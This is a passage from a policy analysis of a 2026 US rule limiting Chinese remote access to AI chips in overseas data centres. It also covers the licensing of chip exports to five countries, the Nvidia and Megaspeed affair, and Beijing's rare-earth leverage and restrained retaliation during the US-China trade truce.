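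The rule also appears to leave out data centres inside the United States. A chip shipped from a US warehouse to a data centre in Texas has not been exported, and the rule's summary refers to "overseas data centers". The Remote Access Security Act could cover foreign customers' use of US data centres, because it would regulate their access directly.

### Example: a Malaysian data centre with a Chinese tenant

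Before the rule, a company needed no licence to sell a Malaysian buyer 2,000 B200s for a data centre in Johor, even if an AI developer headquartered in Beijing wanted to rent some of them.

Since 19 November, the seller has needed a licence to ship the chips, because Malaysia is one of the five listed countries and the buyer is not American. The table shows whether the rental would need a separate licence if BIS granted this one.

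| What the Chinese developer rents | TPP | Licence needed for the rental? |
|---|---|---|
| 300 B200s in Johor | 10.8 million | No |
| 400 B200s in Johor | 14.4 million | Yes |
| 200 B200s in Johor and 200 at a linked site | 14.4 million in total | Yes |
| 200 B200s in Johor and 200 at an unconnected site | 7.2 million at each | No |
| 400 B200s in Johor, for product recommendations only | 14.4 million | No |
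| 800 H200s in Johor | 12.7 million | Yes |

If the developer begins with 300 B200s and later asks for 100 more, the Malaysian operator has to get a licence before providing them. If the developer was already renting 400 before BIS published the rule, the operator has until 17 February to get one.

BIS counts indirect access, so if a Singaporean company rents the 400 chips and lets the Beijing developer use them, the data centre is still over the limit. The rule also covers a Singaporean subsidiary of the developer, because its ultimate parent is Chinese.

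An operator with several Chinese tenants would be wise to add their computing together. Morrison Foerster describes the limit in terms of computing for "companies" from embargoed countries, so two tenants with 200 B200s each could trigger the licence requirement even though neither would alone.

An American owner could bring the chips into Malaysia without the new country licence if someone filed the required reports. It would still need a licence to rent 400 B200s to the Beijing developer, because the American exemption does not apply to remote access.

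### Licences for chips going to five countries

The licence requirement for Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil is meant mainly to prevent diversion, in which someone buys chips legally and then moves them to a forbidden buyer or country. BIS said the five had "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The requirement applies whether or not a Chinese customer is involved.

Whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips must apply for a license. That could be Nvidia, a server manufacturer in Taiwan, or a company in Singapore that sells its chips to another company there. Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) describes companies in the five countries as having to apply, but exporters outside those countries, such as Nvidia, may also have to.

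Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter meets the reporting requirement. The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over local competitors, which have to wait for a licence each time they expand.

Smugglers may respond by using other countries, but the Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS also threatened import restrictions and a lower status under US export controls for governments that tolerate evasion, and said it could blacklist companies involved in the evasion.

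The licence lets officials examine the buyer before a shipment leaves, but it does not show them where the chips are a year later. The Chip Security Act's location checks would give them that information.

### Chip factories and the end of the AI Diffusion Rule

The rule also makes it harder for Chinese companies to have foreign factories make the AI chips they design. BIS already presumed that certain advanced chips were data-centre AI chips, and a factory or packaging company had to show otherwise to avoid the strictest controls. The new rule leaves fewer ways to show this when the designer or its parent company is in a country to which AI chip exports require a licence.

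BIS also formally abolished the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. The rule would have created a worldwide licensing system that treated groups of countries differently. The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

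Abolishing the Biden rule, which nobody had enforced, changed little in practice but clarified the law. The licence requirement now covers the country groups that needed one before the Biden rule, plus the five new countries. BIS kept its claim to control certain chips made abroad with American technology, wherever they go. It removed the Biden rule's separate control on exporting the weights of advanced AI models, so in that respect the November rule loosened the law.

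### Why the rule came in November

The best-supported explanation is criticism at home. Reuters wrote that the Commerce Department was "scrambling to show it is cracking down" after reports that it had ignored the smuggling of Nvidia chips into China and failed to stop Chinese companies from using chips abroad. Reuters also reported that billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips had gone to data centres used by Chinese AI companies in the 18 months since the department promised to replace the Biden rule.

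Chinese companies had also obtained chips for their own overseas sites. According to The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole*, a single industry source told Reuters that hundreds of thousands of advanced chips might have reached Chinese-linked companies abroad before BIS clarified the rules in May 2026. The May guidance did not stop suppliers from servicing equipment already installed.

The department had been working on the rule before it came out. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* cited two people familiar with the process and suggested that the rule could help the department answer its critics. The Nvidia scandal therefore probably affected the rule's timing more than the idea of restricting remote access.

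Trump's trip to China is another possible reason. BIS released the rule as he set off, and Reuters noted that he often threatens or takes action on technology before meeting Xi. In 2025, for example, BIS issued the Affiliates Rule weeks before Trump met Xi at Busan, where he agreed to suspend it. The new rule may also have been meant as a bargaining chip, but Trump did not trade it away in Shenzhen before it took effect.

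### The role of the Treasury and the National Security Council

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally writes its own rules, but it announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that this one was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told The Next Web, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

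BIS did not explain the arrangement, but a likely reason is that the White House had lost patience with the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, had reportedly been holding up limits on Nvidia's sales. Lutnick still accompanied Trump to China that week, which Reuters took as a sign of the president's continued support.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's own department helped write the rule, so it was not the work of officials trying to undermine his talks with China. A week earlier, Washington had extended the suspension of the Affiliates Rule, keeping its side of the truce. The administration evidently thought it could uphold the truce while tightening the chip controls.

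### Megaspeed and Huang's resignation

US officials suspect Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore and an Nvidia partner, of diverting Nvidia chips.

A headline in The Information linked the relationship to more than $7 billion of Nvidia chip sales to China, nearly three times Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales there in the quarter to 25 October. The total alone does not show how many chips entered China illegally, because a cloud company in Singapore could serve Chinese customers legally by renting them access to chips, or illegally by sending them the hardware.

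Under the November rule, new chips for a Singaporean cloud company now need a licence, and so do large rentals to Chinese customers.

PBS News' *The Nvidia scandal is heightening America's AI rivalry with China* (2026) mentions reports that the woman was a suspected Chinese spy. That remains an allegation, and the case for the rule does not depend on it. The important question for export controls is whether Nvidia examined Megaspeed carefully enough, given its chief executive's personal interest. The relationship is a good reason to ask, but it is not evidence that Nvidia knowingly helped divert chips.

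### The meeting in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, in southern China, because the city was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. It is unclear whether they discussed chips. Xi had a new reason to raise the subject, and the US cabinet member formally responsible for export controls had travelled with Trump. But Ng reported that the chip dispute was still unresolved after the meeting, which could mean either that they discussed it without agreeing or that they avoided it.

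The rule makes it less likely that the quiet on chips in September came from a private promise by Trump to Xi not to add new chip restrictions. If he made one, it either lasted less than eight weeks or did not cover rented chips. That would have been a large omission, because renting was the main legal way for Chinese developers to use Blackwell.

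## Did the risk of Chinese retaliation keep Washington quiet about chips?

The risk of retaliation probably helps explain why Washington did not tighten its chip controls before the September summit. American industry still depended heavily on Chinese rare earths in 2026, and Beijing had shown in 2025 how quickly it could cut supplies. The risk does not explain why Washington did not offer to ease the controls, since Beijing would have had no reason to retaliate against that. In November the administration issued a major new chip rule despite the risk. Beijing threatened countermeasures but had not imposed them by late November, and the trade truce was still in place.

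### The argument from mutual damage

The argument is that each government could badly hurt the other's industry, so both left technology controls alone to protect the truce. China could withhold rare earths and other minerals, and the United States could bring back the Affiliates Rule, restrict more chipmaking equipment or raise tariffs.

As the May summit in Beijing ended, Chris McGuire, a technology specialist, told the Council on Foreign Relations' *Media Briefing* that the result was a freeze. He said the Trump administration had imposed no new technology controls and had skipped the usual yearly updates to the rules on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. His account overlooks the H20 licence requirement and the Affiliates Rule, both from 2025, but it fairly describes the months after the Busan summit. McGuire expected the freeze to last at least until September. He thought it favoured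 Beijing, which still required licences for rare earths and magnets while Washington had nothing comparable.

China's controls on rare earths have "repeatedly restrained" American use of tariffs, sanctions, blacklists and export controls, according to *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

The risk of retaliation explains well why Washington added no new restrictions and kept the Affiliates Rule suspended. It is a weaker explanation for why American officials didn't offer China better chips, since an offer would have been a way to reduce that risk. It also doesn't explain well why Xi didn't ask for relief, as he would have risked little by asking. Lutnick and Greer gave other reasons for leaving chips out, weak Chinese demand and the wish to stay ahead in AI, although they were unlikely to admit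 publicly that they feared shortages.

### The dispute of autumn 2025

The fear of Chinese retaliation goes back to April 2025. On 4 April, two days after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets containing two of them, dysprosium and terbium. Within weeks, carmakers in the United States, Europe and Japan reported shortages that could stop production. Washington and Beijing negotiated a 90-day truce to restart exports.

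Even then, China was slow to grant licences. By 9 September its Commerce Ministry had approved only 19 of 141 applications in a European Chamber of Commerce sample cited by the Institute for Energy Research. One member of the chamber put its costs at "millions of euros". Exports of yttrium, which protects jet engines from heat, also fell. CSIS reports that China shipped 17 tonnes to the United States between April and December 2025, down 95% from 333 tonnes in the eight months before the controls.

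American and Chinese negotiators reached a new understanding in Madrid in mid-September 2025. It broke down within weeks:

- On 29 September BIS extended its blacklists to subsidiaries through the Affiliates Rule.
- On 9 October China announced much wider rare-earth controls. It added five more elements and claimed control over foreign-made products containing even traces of Chinese rare earths. It also restricted the technology and skilled workers that foreign projects could hire from China.
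- On 10 October Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods from 1 November.
- On 30 October Trump and Xi met in Busan, where each side suspended its new controls for a year and Trump dropped the tariff.

Beijing got this result mostly with a threat. The October controls had barely begun to apply, and China's total rare-earth exports rose 9% that month to 4,343.5 tonnes, according to *China's October rare earth exports rise 9% from September*. The damage to factories came from the April 2025 licensing system, which stayed in force. The September 2026 truce extension also left the system in place, according to the *Rare Earth Trade Report* (2026) by Silverado, an American policy group.

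The German Marshall Fund expected Beijing to conclude that "escalating to de-escalate" had worked. China had shown that it could get an American export control suspended within five weeks, and it kept the April licences, although formally the two sides had only returned to their Madrid understanding. Beijing would probably use the method again.

### How China can retaliate

Rare-earth licences are Beijing's most powerful tool. Exporters have to name the final user before shipping, and officials can approve, refuse or delay the application. They don't have to announce a delay, so China can reduce supplies without openly breaking the truce. Officials also learn from the applications who uses which material, and Sanderson (2026), a research paper on China's rare-earth supply chain, has a section on this intelligence gathering.

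The suspended October controls would reach further. They would work much like the American rules that cover foreign chips made with US technology. A German company selling a motor to an American customer could need Beijing's permission because the motor's magnets contain a small amount of Chinese metal.

China has several other tools, and it has used all of them since 2024:

- **Bans on particular minerals.** In December 2024, a day after the Biden administration widened its chip controls, China banned most exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States and tightened its checks on graphite. Chipmakers and weapons manufacturers use several of these. Beijing suspended the ban in November 2025.
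- **Investigations of chip companies.** In September 2025 China's market regulator found that Nvidia had broken antitrust law after buying the network company Mellanox, and in October it opened a case against Qualcomm. Fines can reach 10% of a company's sales in the previous year. For Nvidia, 10% of its revenue from China alone would have been about $1.7 billion. Beijing agreed in Busan to end its retaliation against American chip companies, but it can open new cases.
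- **Blacklists.** A company on the export-control list cannot get Chinese goods with both civilian and military uses. The separate "unreliable entities" list can bar a foreign company from trading with China or investing there.
- **Blocking rules.** The government can order companies in China not to comply with a foreign law. A company that obeys the American rule then risks a lawsuit in China, and one that obeys Beijing risks punishment in the United States. China used these rules for the first time in 2026, after Washington sanctioned Chinese oil refineries over the Iran war, Terzer reports.
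- **Purchases.** China can stop buying American soybeans and turn to Brazil, as it did in 2025. It can also delay aircraft orders.

Some forms of retaliation would hurt China as well. A factory that cannot get Chinese magnets will look for another supplier, and CSIS argues that China's export controls have "backfired" by prompting other countries to build supply chains without China. Antitrust cases against Nvidia have also become less of a threat, because Beijing was already limiting imports of the company's H200 chips.

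### American dependence in 2026

The United States mined and processed more rare earths in 2025 than it had in decades, but its production of rare-earth compounds and metals, at 8,900 tonnes, met only a third of consumption. Imports supplied the other 18,100 tonnes, and 71% of those came from China, so China supplied about 48% of what American industry used.

Even that share understates the problem, because the other sources cannot replace every Chinese product. China refines 91% of the world's rare earths and makes 94% of the most common type of high-strength magnet, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *Chinese Customs Data Reveal Deeper US Dependence on Chinese Rare Earths*. The United States imports all its yttrium. It also buys magnets inside finished goods, which the figures for magnet imports exclude. An electric car's motor contains one to two kilograms of magnets, so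 the 451,575 electric cars imported in 2025 contained at least 450 tonnes.

Beijing has not yet used some of its leverage. For example, it has no export controls on lanthanum, which American oil refineries need to turn crude oil into petrol, diesel and jet fuel. The United States has taken about 64% of China's lanthanum oxide exports since 2023, and most producers elsewhere cannot make the oxide at a profit because it sells for about $1 a kilogram.

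Weapons manufacturers were especially exposed to Chinese retaliation. Heidi Crebo-Rediker said at the Council on Foreign Relations briefing that the United States had used up many of its advanced weapons in the Middle East and needed Chinese rare earths to replace them. From 1 January 2027, nine days before the truce ends, a Defense Department rule will bar contractors from using Chinese rare earths and magnets. CSIS doubted that contractors could comply without much more production outside China.

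American buyers complained throughout the truce that China was sending too little. In December 2025 more than a dozen companies, officials and trade experts said magnets were arriving but the materials Americans needed to make their own were not, according to *US rare earth buyers still see China curbs despite Trump deal*. In February 2026 aerospace organisations warned of yttrium shortages, and manufacturers were rationing the metal. In May the White House said China would address American concerns about shortages of yttrium and three other materials. Henry Sanderson of the Royal United Services Institute told S&P Global (2026) that the wording suggested China would keep its licensing system.

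Chinese shipments to the United States did not return to normal over the summer, as the table shows. The first figure comes from a CSIS analysis in IANS's *Chip curbs, mineral supplies test Trump’s China diplomacy ahead of Xi talks* (2026) and the others from Silverado's *China’s Global Exports of Rare Earths* (2026).

| Product | Recent deliveries | Earlier deliveries | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
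| Compounds and metals under the April 2025 controls | 19.3 tonnes a month, November 2025 to September 2026 | 76.8 tonnes a month before the controls | −75% |
| The same compounds and metals, single month | 29 tonnes in July 2026, nearly all yttrium oxide | Often above 50 tonnes a month | Still well below |
| Magnets | 3,521 tonnes, January to July 2026 | 4,212 tonnes, January to July 2024 | −16% |

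Semafor's *Chinese magnet shipments to US fall despite trade truce* (2026) reports a similar fall in magnet shipments, to 20% below the 2022 to 2024 average.

Other buyers did better than the United States. From the first seven months of 2024 to the same period of 2026, Chinese magnet exports rose 17% to the European Union, 24% to South Korea and 39% to India. Global Trade Alert, which monitors trade policy, suggested in May that the US shortfall might be "delayed punishment" for the trade war of 2025. That is plausible for the raw materials. Global Trade Alert also said the United States had received no yttrium since Busan, which is hard to reconcile with CSIS's count of 20 tonnes in February 2026 alone.

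Punishment is a weaker explanation for the fall in magnet shipments. American companies were buying more from Japan, Europe and Southeast Asia, and they imported more magnets even as the total weight fell, because many of the new ones were smaller. Chinese exports of rare-earth products to the United States had also halved between January and February 2025, two months before the first controls, according to Asia Business Daily's *China's Rare Earth Exports to US Fall Again in November*.

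China's treatment of Japan is a better example of deliberate retaliation. China tightened its export controls on Japan in January 2026 over Japanese support for Taiwan, and shipments of the controlled compounds and metals fell almost to zero.

A month after Busan, *The Rare Earth Pause* (Herndon 2025) predicted that China would still be able to use rare earths as leverage by November 2026, but that this would not "hit anywhere near as hard". The American position improved more slowly than that. Washington invested more than $7.3 billion, by CSIS's count, including $400 million for a stake in the mining company MP Materials. But new mines and refineries take years to build, and the shipment figures show that American buyers were still exposed when Xi came to Washington.

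### Retaliation during the truce

The truce had not stopped China from retaliating. In June 2026 the Pentagon labelled several leading Chinese technology companies as linked to the military. On 22 June Beijing put ten American firms on its export-control list and barred 46 from selling to the Chinese government, according to *US-China rare earth clash 2.0* (Seth, 2026). The order also forbade anyone in any country from passing Chinese goods with military uses to the ten firms.

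Beijing's targets included MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, the companies that had received the most federal money to reduce American dependence on China. They had been awarded $550 million and $1.6 billion, according to *China Targets the U.S. Rare Earth Comeback* (2026), a brief from the hawkish Foundation for Defense of Democracies. Beijing had picked targets that mattered to Washington without cutting off ordinary American manufacturers.

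The wider October controls stayed suspended and the two governments extended the truce three months later, so FDD's conclusion that the pause in the minerals conflict was over was premature. Wendy Cutler of the Asia Society Policy Institute was closer when she told Seth that the measures showed "how fragile the bilateral truce is". The episode is a useful guide to November because it shows that Beijing could answer an American measure with a limited one of its own and keep the truce.

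### What analysts expected from new chip restrictions

The most specific warning came in May, when Terzer wrote that Beijing tied stable relations to American restraint and regarded the MATCH Act, the bill to tighten controls on chipmaking equipment, as a possible trigger for renewed escalation. If Washington "doubles down on unilateral measures", she wrote, the truce might not hold. Trivium China similarly thought that Beijing would not tolerate a sudden escalation.

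American officials were preparing for a possible Chinese response when BIS issued the overseas data-centre rule on 16 November, according to the Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026).

Four specialists commented in the nine days after the rule. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, spoke in China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026), and the other three in The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026).

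| Specialist | Date published | Reasoning | Response expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alicia Garcia Herrero, Natixis | 20 November | Beijing blames the rule on divisions in the administration and sees Trump as its "best option" | Intensive talks with friendly American officials before the G20 summit in December |
| Zhou Mi, researcher at China's Commerce Ministry | 25 November | US agencies have "different practices", and much depends on the harm to Chinese companies | Patience for now, with action possible later |
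| Zhao Minghao, Fudan University | 25 November | Beijing is keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce | Escalation if the next American chip measure "goes further" |
| Dennis Wilder, Georgetown University, formerly of the CIA | 25 November | Trump's support for Nvidia's Jensen Huang reassures Beijing that he believes in selling chips to China | No specific forecast |

These four already knew that Beijing had not retaliated at once, so what happened in November is not a fair test of their judgement. Zhao's forecast is about the next restriction. Zhou works for the ministry that would carry out any retaliation, so his remarks may have been partly a message to Washington.

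### Beijing's response to the November rule

China's Foreign Ministry and Commerce Ministry both protested the day after the announcement, two days before the rule took effect. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the rule "typical economic coercion" and promised "necessary measures", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), but did not specify which US actions would trigger them.

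Both ministries also said that the rule went against what Trump and Xi had agreed. The published truce terms don't prevent new chip controls, but Beijing may have believed that the freeze McGuire described was an unwritten part of the deal.

Xi welcomed Trump at the airport in Shenzhen on 18 November. Ng reports that Xi had not done this for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Xi and Trump met for about an hour the next day. According to the Chinese account, Xi said that disagreements they could not resolve at once should be "managed constructively" to keep them from escalating. China Briefing's *Shenzhen APEC 2026* (2026) reported that the talks produced no tariff changes.

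The mineral ban was a clearer test of whether Beijing would retaliate. The ban's suspension was due to end on 27 November, and Beijing could have retaliated simply by letting the suspension lapse. Instead, the Commerce Ministry extended it on 24 November to 27 January 2027. Soon afterwards, a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines announced an order for 50 Boeing jets, the largest from a Chinese airline since 2017.

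Analysts in Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) tied the extension to the timing of the truce. Zhou described it as "continued goodwill and flexibility" in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). China conceded little by extending the suspension. American imports of raw gallium from China had all but stopped after March 2025 and did not recover when Beijing lifted the ban, according to CSIS's *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem* (2026). China also kept its ban on selling goods with military uses to the American armed forces. Still, Beijing chose not to let the suspension lapse, which would have been an easy way to punish Washington.

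The truce therefore held through late November despite the rule, with the reciprocal suspensions still in force. It is harder to tell whether China retaliated quietly, because officials can slow rare-earth licences without saying so, and detailed data on China's November exports were not due until around 20 December.

### Why Beijing held back

Beijing's mild response is evidence against the strongest warning, that any serious new chip restriction would end the truce. The more careful warnings could still be right, because Beijing had several reasons to wait.

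Nobody yet knew how much the rule would hurt Chinese companies, because that depended on how many licences BIS granted. But the potential damage was large. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented overseas data centres would provide nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7%. If BIS refuses most applications, the rule will harm Chinese companies and so meet Zhou's condition.

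Xi also had reasons to avoid a quarrel that month. He was hosting the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen and expected to see Trump again at the G20 summit in Florida in December. He was preparing for a Communist Party congress in 2027, where he is widely expected to win a fourth term, and stable relations with the United States would let him concentrate on domestic politics.

Divisions in Washington gave Beijing another reason to be patient. The New York Times reported, according to IANS, that Greer, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and much of the National Security Council staff supported broader limits on China's access to AI chips, while Lutnick wanted a softer approach. Supporters of a tougher policy feared that Trump might reverse the new rule or bargain it away, and Beijing could reasonably hope that he would. Its hopes probably rose when Nvidia brought Huang back as chief executive after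 Trump lobbied for his return. Wilder thought China had probably planned the mineral extension before Huang's return but might have announced it a few days early as a signal to Trump.

Simple delay is less convincing, because Beijing has usually acted faster.

| American action | Chinese response | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| Wider chip controls, 2 December 2024 | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States | 1 day |
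| New tariffs, 2 April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths | 2 days |
| Affiliates Rule, 29 September 2025 | Much wider rare-earth controls | 10 days |
| Pentagon list of Chinese companies, June 2026 | Blacklisting of ten American firms; 46 barred from government sales | Within weeks |
| Ban on Chinese AI in federal civilian agencies, October 2026 | Protest | No countermeasure in the statement |
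| Overseas data-centre rule, 16 November 2026 | Protest and conditional threat | Mineral ban still suspended after 8 days |

Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reported the October protest. Beijing had evidently become more cautious in the autumn, and the rule's timing may have contributed to that caution. Washington issued the rule a week after both governments had put the truce extension into effect, so retaliating would have meant disturbing a new agreement.

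The rule also weakens the case that fear had kept Washington quiet in September. American dependence on Chinese rare earths had hardly changed in eight weeks, but the pressure at home had, after the Republicans' defeat in the midterm elections and the Nvidia scandal. Greer, who led the trade talks with Bessent and knew the risk well, was among those who wanted broader chip limits. Fear of retaliation probably made the administration wait for a better moment but did not stop it from acting.

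Beijing will have several chances to reconsider. The truce ends on 10 January 2027 and the suspension of the mineral ban ends on 27 January, both before existing data centres must have their licences. Greer also expected to finish the American investigation into Chinese overcapacity by the end of 2026, although people familiar with the plans told The Straits Times that any new tariffs would not push the total above the agreed levels. If Congress passes the MATCH Act, it will test Chinese restraint more than the November rule, because Chinese chip factories cannot rent their machines abroad.
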